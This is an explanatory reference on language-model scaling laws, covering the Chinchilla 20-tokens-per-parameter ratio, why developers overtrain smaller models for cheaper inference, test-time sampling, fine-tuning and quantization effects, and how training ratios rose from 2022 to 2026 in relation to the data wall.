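# Overtraining beyond the Chinchilla ratio and the timing of the data wall

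## Compute-optimal training, overtraining and the data wall

Overtraining means training a language model on more text, relative to its size, than would give the lowest error for the computing power used. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind found that a given amount of computing power yields the lowest error at about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. This became known as the Chinchilla ratio, after the model they trained to test it. Developers have since used hundreds or even thousands of tokens per parameter, mainly because a smaller model costs less to run after training.

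Overtraining matters for forecasts of the "data wall", the point at which the largest training run would need all the usable text that people have made public. It trains a model on more text for the same computing power, so it seems to bring the wall closer. But it also suggests that developers are not short of text, since they would be unlikely to use so much if they were. Both inferences depend on a few formulas and definitions.

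### What a training run costs

A token is usually a word or part of a word. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) put it at about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

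The loss measures a model's prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was about 13.5%. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable.

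The cost of all this follows a simple rule, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived by counting arithmetic operations. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That gives 6N operations per token, and for D tokens

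C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, but not much hangs on them: when Hoffmann and colleagues did a fuller count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, they came within 10% of 6ND every time. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, N here means the active parameters.

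Once a developer has fixed the compute budget C, the product of model size N and training tokens D is fixed too, so halving the model allows training on twice as much text. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers studied which split between N and D gives the lowest loss, known as the "compute-optimal" split.

### How the advice changed between 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that extra compute should go mostly into model size. In their fits, the optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the optimal amount of text only as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, the optimal model would be about 29 times larger and train on only 3.5 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. They also remarked that hardware constraints tended to lead researchers to train smaller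 models for longer than was efficient, so overtraining predates the Chinchilla ratio now used to define it.

The large models of the next two years followed the advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. If the 2020 exponents had held up, a thousandfold increase in compute would have required only about six times as much text, and there would be little reason to worry about a data wall.

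Hoffmann and colleagues revisited how best to split compute between model size and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with a little over 16 billion. The shortest runs used 5 billion tokens and the longest 500 billion. From these runs they estimated the best split in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained each of a fixed set of model sizes over four different lengths and found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. It also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Loss at each budget was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models did badly and larger ones were trained on too little text. With both methods, the best model size and the best amount of text each grew roughly as the square root of compute,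 so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

The remaining method was to fit one equation to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the Chinchilla loss law. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B/D^β the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, with diminishing returns. To find the best split, one minimises L while holding 6ND constant. At the minimum a slightly larger model with slightly less text does no better and no worse, which happens when

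αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are equal, the optimal N and D grow in proportion as compute rises. The best ratio drifts if the exponents differ, so a single ratio can hold at every scale only if they are close.

In the published fit they did not come out especially close (0.34 and 0.28), and this caused some confusion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, pointed out that the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, against the 20 that DeepMind had actually used and that the two other methods supported. They recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss off the colour of its dot, and fitted the law again. Their version is

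L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

which implies a ratio of around 20. The fault lay in the fitting procedure, where the optimisation had stopped too early, and the original team confirmed it. The correction therefore strengthened the 20-to-1 rule, by bringing the third method into line with the other two.

Using its first method, DeepMind projected that a 1-billion-parameter model would need about 20 billion tokens, a 10-billion-parameter model about 205 billion, a 1-trillion-parameter model about 21 trillion, and a 10-trillion-parameter model about 216 trillion.

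The team then tested the prediction at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on nearly every other test. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, and its larger training set carried more risk of containing test material. In a smaller, better-controlled trial at 10^21 FLOP, the team trained one model of the size that Kaplan's fits recommended (about 4.7 billion parameters) and one of the size their own recommended (2.8 billion). The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

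Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2020 result to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, and a run does best if the rate has shrunk to a low value by the time training ends. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run and read off losses along the way, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Small budgets then seemed to favour small models trained for longer, and the estimated growth in model size with budget was too steep. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to the 2020 study's omission of embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary and make up a large share of a very small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the steep growth in new runs with Kaplan's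 batch size, schedule and way of counting parameters. Whatever each factor contributed, the disagreement therefore looks like a matter of experimental set-up, and the 2022 advice is the better guide at large scale.

The best ratio is not necessarily 20 tokens per parameter at every compute budget. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds the Chinchilla data consistent with parameters and tokens growing in proportion, while *Skaling* (2026) finds that the best ratio falls as compute rises. Twenty is the reference point here.

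### Overtraining at a fixed budget

A model trained above the compute-optimal ratio is overtrained, and one trained below it, as Gopher was, is undertrained. Overtraining is different from overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and does worse on new text. An overtrained model keeps improving as it sees more text, but less than it would have if the developer had used part of the same compute to make it larger. Sometimes the developer can't make it larger, for instance when the model has to fit in a phone's memory.

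Call the overtraining factor k, so that the ratio D/N is 20k. Substituting N = D/(20k) into C = 6ND gives

D = √k × √(20C/6)

and, for the parameters,

N = (1/√k) × √(C/120)

These are the compute-optimal values when k = 1. At fixed compute, an overtraining factor of k multiplies the number of tokens by the square root of k and divides the number of parameters by the same factor. A model overtrained by a factor of 100 therefore needs ten times as many tokens as a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute, and has a tenth as many parameters.

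A compute budget of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP can train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the recipe for the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, an overtraining factor of about 94. The square root of that factor is 9.7, so the compute-optimal use of the same budget is a model 9.7 times larger trained on 9.7 times less text. The corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues gives the following results for the two models.

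| | Compute-optimal | Overtrained |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 77 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.55 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 1,875 |
| Penalty for limited size (nats) | 0.079 | 0.173 |
| Penalty for limited text (nats) | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Total loss (nats) | 1.97 | 2.02 |

In the compute-optimal model, the two penalties are nearly equal. In the overtrained model, most of the avoidable loss comes from its small size, and more text would do little to reduce it. Overtraining raises the loss by about 0.05 nats, so the typical probability of the right token drops from about 14.0% to 13.2%. In exchange, the developer gets a model that takes roughly a tenth of the compute to run. The loss figures are rough because both models lie well outside the range of the runs used to fit the law, which went up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

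Rearranging the same equation gives the compute at which a training run needs D tokens: C = 6D²/(20k), where k is the overtraining factor. Compared with a run at the Chinchilla ratio, a run overtrained by a factor of five needs the same amount of text at a fifth of the compute.

### What the data wall is

Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI forecast when "the full stock will be used in a training run". To estimate this stock, they take the text on the indexed web, remove the low-quality part, and scale up the rest to account for the benefit of training on it more than once. This effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens. The data wall is the point at which the largest training run would need all of it, which their central forecast puts in 2028.

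The data wall is defined in terms of a single training run because training does not use up text, so developers can train the next model on the whole corpus again. DeepMind trained Gopher, Chinchilla and its scaling runs on the same collection, MassiveText. If ten developers each train a model on the same 15 trillion tokens, they need only 15 trillion tokens between them. The total number of tokens processed by all the world's models therefore has no bearing on the wall.

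A high ratio of training tokens to parameters does not by itself mean that the data wall is close. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table has a ratio of 1,875, but its 15 trillion tokens are only a twentieth of the effective stock. A compute-optimal model with 750 billion parameters would need the same number of tokens. The distance to the wall depends on the number of tokens in the largest runs, so it matters a good deal whether developers overtrain only their small models or also their flagship models, which use the most training compute in each generation.

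The number of tokens a model sees during training can differ from the number of unique tokens in its training set. One full pass through the set is called an epoch, and the two counts agree only if training stops within the first. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives them separate symbols, which makes the Chinchilla law the special case in which they are equal. Compute depends on tokens seen, since a repeated sentence takes as much compute to process as a new one, while the amount of text needed depends on unique tokens. Even Chinchilla's run repeated some data. It went through the Wikipedia part of MassiveText 3.4 times and the largest web portion 1.24 times, but saw only about a fifth of the news. Based on the shares in DeepMind's table, at most about 1.27 trillion of the 1.4 trillion tokens seen were unique.

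So a developer can overtrain a model without finding any new text. The blog post *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* reports a small test of this from July 2026. For the model in question 20 tokens per parameter came to 3.2 billion tokens, and training on that amount gave a loss of 3.419. Doubling the training with 3.2 billion fresh tokens brought the loss down to 3.325. Doubling it by going through the original 3.2 billion a second time brought it down to 3.326. These are single runs of a tiny model, and one repetition is a mild case, but they show why a ratio computed from tokens seen can overstate how much text a developer had to collect. (The effective stock already includes an allowance for repetition, so 300 trillion effective tokens stand for a smaller quantity of distinct text.)

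The rest of this reference covers two questions. Did the move to ratios far above 20 bring forward the date at which a training run would need all usable public text? And does that move show that developers were not short of text?

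## Why the cost of running a model favours overtraining

The Chinchilla ratio gives the way to train a model to a given loss with the least compute, but it leaves out inference, when the developer runs the trained model for users. Each token the model reads or writes during inference needs only the forward pass, or about 2N operations, so it takes a third as much compute as a training token.

A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 140 billion operations on every token for as long as it stays in service, and a 35-billion-parameter model uses half that. If the developer can bring the smaller model to the same loss by training it on more text, the extra training is a single payment, while the saving comes back with each token served. The two balance when the number of tokens served reaches

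extra training compute / (2 × (N_large − N_small))

The Llama 3 recipe uses 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 33 billion parameters and take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The 8-billion-parameter model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5.5 times as much. The smaller model saves about 50 billion operations on each token it serves, so it has to serve roughly 12 trillion tokens to make up for the extra training compute.

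*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) puts demand for popular models at billions of tokens a day, based on reports from 2021 and 2022. The extra training would take more than six years to pay off at five billion tokens a day, but only 12 days at a trillion.

### Choosing a model for its whole working life

Sardana and colleagues, who worked at the data company Databricks, turned this trade into an optimisation problem. DeepMind had fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. The Databricks team fixed the loss and looked for the lowest compute over the model's lifetime. If a developer expects the model to serve D_inf tokens, the problem is to choose N and D so as to minimise

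6ND + 2N·D_inf

while holding E + A/N^α + B/D^β at the chosen loss. It has no general solution in closed form, so the team solved it numerically, but the condition that holds at the minimum is easy to read:

αA/N^α = (1 + D_inf/(3D)) × βB/D^β

This is the compute-optimal condition with one factor added. With no inference, the factor is 1 and the result is the Chinchilla split. If the model will serve three times as many tokens as it trained on, inference takes as much compute as training and the factor is 2, so the developer should accept a larger penalty for limited size to get a smaller penalty for limited text. Demand well below the number of training tokens hardly changes the best split. If a developer expects to serve 100 billion tokens and wants the quality that DeepMind's law predicts for 7 billion parameters, the best choice is 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times as much text.

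When a developer expects heavy demand, training a smaller model on more text can reduce total compute. In Sardana and colleagues' main example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 1.56 trillion tokens and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Training that model takes 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and serving it takes 6.0 × 10^23, for a total of 8.8 × 10^23. The developer could instead reach the same quality with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 4.4 trillion tokens, 2.84 times as much text. Training would then take 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but serving would take only 2.7 × 10^23, reducing the total by 28%.

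In this example, the ratio rises from 52 tokens per parameter to about 326. It starts at 52 rather than the usual 20 because the team used DeepMind's published constants, which imply too high a ratio when only training is considered. The saving is therefore measured against a model that is already overtrained by the usual standard.

Counting operations also understates the case for small models, because an operation costs more in inference than in training. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and memory speed limits the pace, leaving most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues report that chips typically reach 40–60% of their peak speed in training but can fall to about 1% when generating text. They repeated their optimisation in dollars, assuming that chips run at 50% of peak speed when training and reading prompts and 1% when writing answers, and that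 an average request has 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens.

For the same 30-billion-parameter quality and 5 trillion tokens of demand (17.5 billion requests), minimising operations gives a 16.4-billion-parameter model trained on about 200 tokens per parameter. Minimising dollars gives an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 per parameter, and cuts the lifetime cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. Idle chips therefore contribute more than the operation count to pushing the best ratio into the thousands. However, 1% utilisation is the bottom of the range and comes from processing few requests at a time. A busy service that processes many together would use its chips more fully, so its best ratio would be lower.

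Several assumptions carry these results. The developer has to estimate demand before training begins. Two models with equal loss have to attract equal demand, although Sardana and colleagues remark that the smaller one might attract more because it answers faster. And the developer has to have enough text: the team describes its setting as "data rich" but short of compute. The calculation shows what a developer with plenty of text should do, so it can't by itself show that developers have plenty. (Epoch AI's forecasters capture the same motive in a model of a developer's profits.)

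### The compute penalty

A smaller model takes more compute to train to the same loss, and the corrected Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much more. The table below starts from a model of Chinchilla's size and shows how much text smaller models would need to match its loss. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP, and the last two columns add the compute for serving 10 trillion or 100 trillion tokens.

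| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total, 10 trillion served | Total, 100 trillion served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.59 | 1.99 | 14.6 |
| 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 104 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 7.8 |
| 23 billion | 9.6 trillion | 410 | 1.34 | 1.81 | 6.0 |
| 17.5 billion | 30 trillion | 1,690 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 14 billion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 14.5 |

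Moderate overtraining adds little to training compute. Halving the model raises it by only 30%, because the loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and training data. A model a quarter of the size needs over five times the compute, and one a fifth of the size needs about 20 times. Under the scaling law, no amount of training data would let a model below about 11 billion parameters match the 70-billion-parameter model, because the loss due to limited size alone would exceed the larger model's total avoidable loss.

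Of these five models, the 35-billion-parameter one needs the fewest total operations for training and inference when 10 trillion tokens are served, and the 23-billion-parameter one needs the fewest at 100 trillion. So even very heavy use justifies ratios no higher than the hundreds if a developer counts only operations. The higher price of an operation in inference has to account for much of the overtraining beyond that.

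The square-root rule for token use assumes fixed compute. Keeping the loss fixed instead requires more compute, so token use rises by the square root of the product of the overtraining factor k and the compute penalty. For the 35-billion-parameter model, k is 5.2 and the penalty is 1.3, which gives 2.6 times the text. The model in the table's last row has only 14 billion parameters, but training it to match the loss of a model from 2022 would take nearly half the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens.

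### Training at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

The lower rows of that table extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the law, few of which went much past 100 tokens per parameter. An earlier analysis by Harm de Vries suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on web text and code, using 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter without repeating any data.

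Loss kept falling at every model size they tested. A 150-million-parameter model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens. As loss fell, scores on a broad set of tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading rose, and loss predicted those scores closely. The team also grouped the runs by tokens per parameter and plotted loss against training compute. The lines for ratios from 20 to 500 were almost parallel, so additional compute lowered loss at a similar rate in each of those groups.

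However, only the 150-million-parameter model went past 1,000 tokens per parameter. The 370-million-parameter model stopped at 1,000, the 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a single run, at 20. The experiments rule out a plateau within this range for very small models, but provide little evidence about an 8-billion-parameter model trained on almost 2,000 tokens per parameter.

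When the Chinchilla law is fitted only to runs at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters, it overestimates how much extra text helps at extreme ones. Sardana and colleagues fitted its equation to their own results several times, starting with runs of at most 100 tokens per parameter and adding the longer runs in stages. The fitted curve became flatter each time. With the rounded constants they published, the fit to the shorter runs predicts that going from 20 to 10,000 tokens per parameter would cut the loss of a 150-million-parameter model by about 0.8, while the fit to all the runs predicts about 0.6.

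Even the equation fitted to all the data did not describe the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, and the team concluded that it was too rigid to cover both small and larger models. If the law behind the table has the same bias, the heavily overtrained models would need more text than the table shows, and their compute penalty would be higher.

### Several attempts at each question

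The Databricks calculation treats demand as a total number of tokens, with one answer to each question, a picture that had become dated by 2026. Developers can now spend extra compute when a model is used (test-time scaling) by drawing many independent answers, having the model revise its answer in steps, or letting it reason for longer on hard problems. These methods all raise the number of tokens per question, so overtraining breaks even sooner with the same number of users. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) expect that people will sample models built for research problems hundreds or thousands of times. Neither they nor the Databricks team measured how many tokens a leading model serves in 2026, which a developer would need to know for the break-even calculation above.

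What Roberts and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford, did work out is how repeated sampling changes the best way to train. Their "train-to-test" scaling laws choose the model size N, the training tokens D and the number of attempts k together, under two budgets:

6ND ≤ C_train

2Nk ≤ C_inf

The inference budget, C_inf, is the compute available for each token position in the answer, summed across all attempts. A model with N parameters can make k = C_inf/2N attempts, so at a fixed budget, a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many.

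The measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a small model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and a large one has a 30% chance. The small model has a 94% chance of getting at least one of 27 attempts right, while the large model has a 51% chance of getting at least one of two right. Real tests weaken this effect because they mix easy and hard questions. If the small model had no chance on half of the questions, it could not score above 50%, however many attempts it made.

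Roberts and colleagues modelled this in two ways. One adds a term to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over a test's questions. Once C_inf/2N replaces k, model size affects L in two opposite ways. A larger model has a smaller A/N^α, but for a fixed C_inf it gets fewer attempts, which raises the last term. The best size is therefore smaller than in the original law. The other method predicts pass@k directly and accounts for differences in difficulty between questions by giving the success probabilities a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1.

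The team fitted both laws to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, each trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Of these, 85 came from the 2024 study *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. The team trained the other 21 at higher ratios of tokens to parameters to check the forecasts. When fitted to the older models alone, the extended loss law predicted the new ones with a relative error of 2.8%, and the direct model of pass@k with an error of 8.4%. Both forecasts were somewhat too optimistic.

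They then compared the best overtrained model with the compute-optimal one on eight tasks: four existing tests and four sets of simple questions that they generated with other AI models. Every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9. The figures are pass@k, with model sizes in brackets.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
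| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| SciQ (science exams) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Everyday cause and effect | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
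| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) |

The overtrained model won every time, but it also got many more attempts. The inference budget allows about 27 attempts for a 37-million-parameter model, two for a 455-million-parameter model and one for a 901-million-parameter model. On LAMBADA, the small model had been trained on around 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 20. The result shows that many attempts by a small model beat one or two by a larger model, but it doesn't show which model gives the better single answer.

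On five of the eight tasks, the "compute-optimal" model was the largest in the collection, with 901 million parameters. At that training budget, it could have been trained on only about five tokens per parameter, which makes it undertrained by the usual rule and a weak baseline for comparing performance over repeated attempts.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and the inference budget does not include this checking. Developers can often test code, but there may be no easy way to check an essay or a medical answer, and then 27 attempts are much less useful than pass@k suggests.

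For larger models there are only forecasts. Roberts and colleagues set the inference budget at 140 billion operations, about what one forward pass through the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla takes, and extended their laws to training runs of 10^25 FLOP, almost 400,000 times the compute of the largest run they fitted. Both laws recommend much smaller models and much higher ratios than Chinchilla's. However, three of the four existing tests gave scores near zero. The direction of the effect is plausible, since a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, but its size for a flagship model is a guess.

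(The paper's appendix describes Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, as about "290×" the recommended ratio. In fact 290 is roughly the ratio itself, so the overtraining factor is about 14.)

### Fine-tuning and low precision

The calculations so far assume that two models with the same loss are equally useful. But developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, its main training run. They fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. They also often store its parameters with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Both steps change the parameters, and some evidence suggests that this harms overtrained models more.

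In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at many points in pretraining. They used the same data for every copy and chose the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the copies got steadily better with more pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Its performance had fallen to that of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the losses were small.

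The problem did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That could be because larger models are less prone to it, or because this one had reached only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the small one was near 3,000. We can't tell from these runs which explanation is right.

For a cleaner test, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, letting the learning rate fall to zero in each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The same noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. At first the gains from extra text outweighed this added fragility, but past some point the disturbed model got worse with more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes the model then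 learned the new task less well. Even when the team chose the best rate for each new task, more pretraining eventually made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks.

The paper also proves a version of the result for a simple linear network, which suggests a cause. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and fainter ones later. Each new pattern lowers the loss but adds a direction in which noise can do harm. Once the patterns are faint enough relative to the noise, the added harm outweighs the reduction in loss. Real language models are much more complicated, so the proof only illustrates a possible mechanism.

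Later work suggests that the learning rate contributes to this fragility. Developers reduce it towards the end of pretraining, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports, from saved copies of five language models, that this makes a model "sharper", meaning that its predictions change more when its parameters move slightly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests remedies on models with 60 million parameters, some trained on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter. A higher peak learning rate and an optimiser designed to avoid sharp solutions each reduced the sharpness that matters in fine-tuning. If this carries over to large models, part of the fragility comes from the training recipe, and developers can reduce it without lowering the ratio of tokens to parameters.

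Roberts and colleagues repeated the comparison after fine-tuning their models on three of the science tests. The best ratio fell somewhat, as the OLMo results would suggest, but stayed well above Chinchilla's. On SciQ, after standard fine-tuning, an overtrained 149-million-parameter model scored 56.1% and the 901-million-parameter compute-optimal one scored 29.0%, again with more attempts for the smaller model.

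The evidence on low precision has followed a similar course. Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter and can round to eight, four or even three afterwards, a step called quantization. The Databricks cost estimates assume that rounding to eight bits does no harm. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that harm from rounding grows with the amount of training text. They trained 465 models, mostly of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and described the added loss as

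δ = C_T × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ_P)

where P is the number of bits after rounding and the other symbols are fitted constants. The exponents on D and N came out close to each other, so the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the bits are removed. At a high enough ratio, more text adds more damage than it removes loss, and a longer training run gives a worse model after rounding.

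This would be a problem for developers, because overtraining and quantization both make inference cheaper, but each would reduce the benefit of the other. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) describes the same pattern, with quantization doing more harm to models that are smaller or have trained on more tokens. But Kumar and colleagues measured only loss, not performance on tasks, checked their predictions on models of no more than 1.7 billion parameters, and called the trends suggestive.

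Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of training text causes the harm from rounding. They measured this harm at hundreds of points in the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. One of these models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its error from rounding to four bits rose early, stayed roughly level through trillions of tokens, and jumped only when the developers began to lower the learning rate.

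The team confirmed this with 160-million-parameter models that ended training at different points between about 12 and 100 billion tokens, all of which had similar rounding errors. When the researchers repeated part of the 2024 experiment with its original learning-rate schedule, the damage grew as Kumar and colleagues had reported. When they held the learning rate constant for most of the run, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. Higher learning rates reduced the error, as did averaging the parameters from several points in training.

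The later work looks like the better guide to models in use, because it covers much larger runs and separates the effect of the learning rate schedule from that of the amount of text. SmolLM3 went past 3,000 tokens per parameter without a steady rise in rounding error. Some fragility may remain in very small models, and developers still have to lower the learning rate eventually to get the best loss. They can adjust the schedule to limit rounding error, but no schedule removes the diminishing returns from adding text to a model of fixed size. The compute penalty therefore limits overtraining more firmly than rounding error does, and how much of that penalty a developer should accept depends mainly on how many tokens the model will serve.

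## How far training ratios rose, from Chinchilla to 2026

In practice, developers have raised the ratio far above Chinchilla's 20, and they have gone furthest with their smallest models.

The evidence comes almost entirely from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter or token counts for their closed flagship models, so outsiders can only guess at the ratios. Disclosure is incomplete for some open-weight models too. The passage on training data in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's family of open models, lists the kinds of data and a cut-off date but no token count. Google had reported 14 trillion training tokens for the largest Gemma 3 model.

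In the table below, most figures for models up to July 2025 come from a dataset that Epoch AI compiled from developers' reports. Meta, Alibaba and Zhipu AI published the token counts for Llama 4, Qwen3 and the GLM models. The other figures for 2026 come from *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). Sparse models have two ratios, tokens per active parameter and tokens per total parameter.

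| Model | Date | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 70 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 20 |
| LLaMA-65B | Feb 2023 | 65 | 65 | 1.4 | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | Jul 2023 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | 70 | 70 | 2 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Apr 2024 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
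| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 70 | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 18 | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 37 | 671 | 14.8 | 400 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 17 | 109 | 40 | 2,350 | 367 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 17 | 400 | 22 | 1,290 | 55 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | May 2025 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
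| Qwen3-235B-A22B | May 2025 | 22 | 235 | 36 | 1,640 | 153 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 32 | 1,000 | 15.5 | 484 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | Jul 2025 | 32 | 355 | 23 | 719 | 65 |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 40 | 744 | 28.5 | 713 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Jun 2026 | 13 | 284 | 32 | 2,460 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Jun 2026 | 49 | 1,600 | 33 | 673 | 21 |
| A.X K2 | Aug 2026 | 33 | 688 | 8.2 | 248 | 12 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Nov 2026 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 22 | 5,830 | 5,830 |
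| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | Nov 2026 | 23.6 | 376 | 15.1 | 640 | 40 |

Four of the dense models have about 70 billion parameters, so their ratios differ almost entirely because of the amount of training text. The ratio was 20 for Chinchilla, 29 for Llama 2 70B, 214 for Llama 3 70B and 248 for Qwen2.5-72B. It grew about 2.8 times a year between March 2022 and September 2024. Most of the increase came in the nine months between Llama 2 and Llama 3, when Meta increased its training data from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion.

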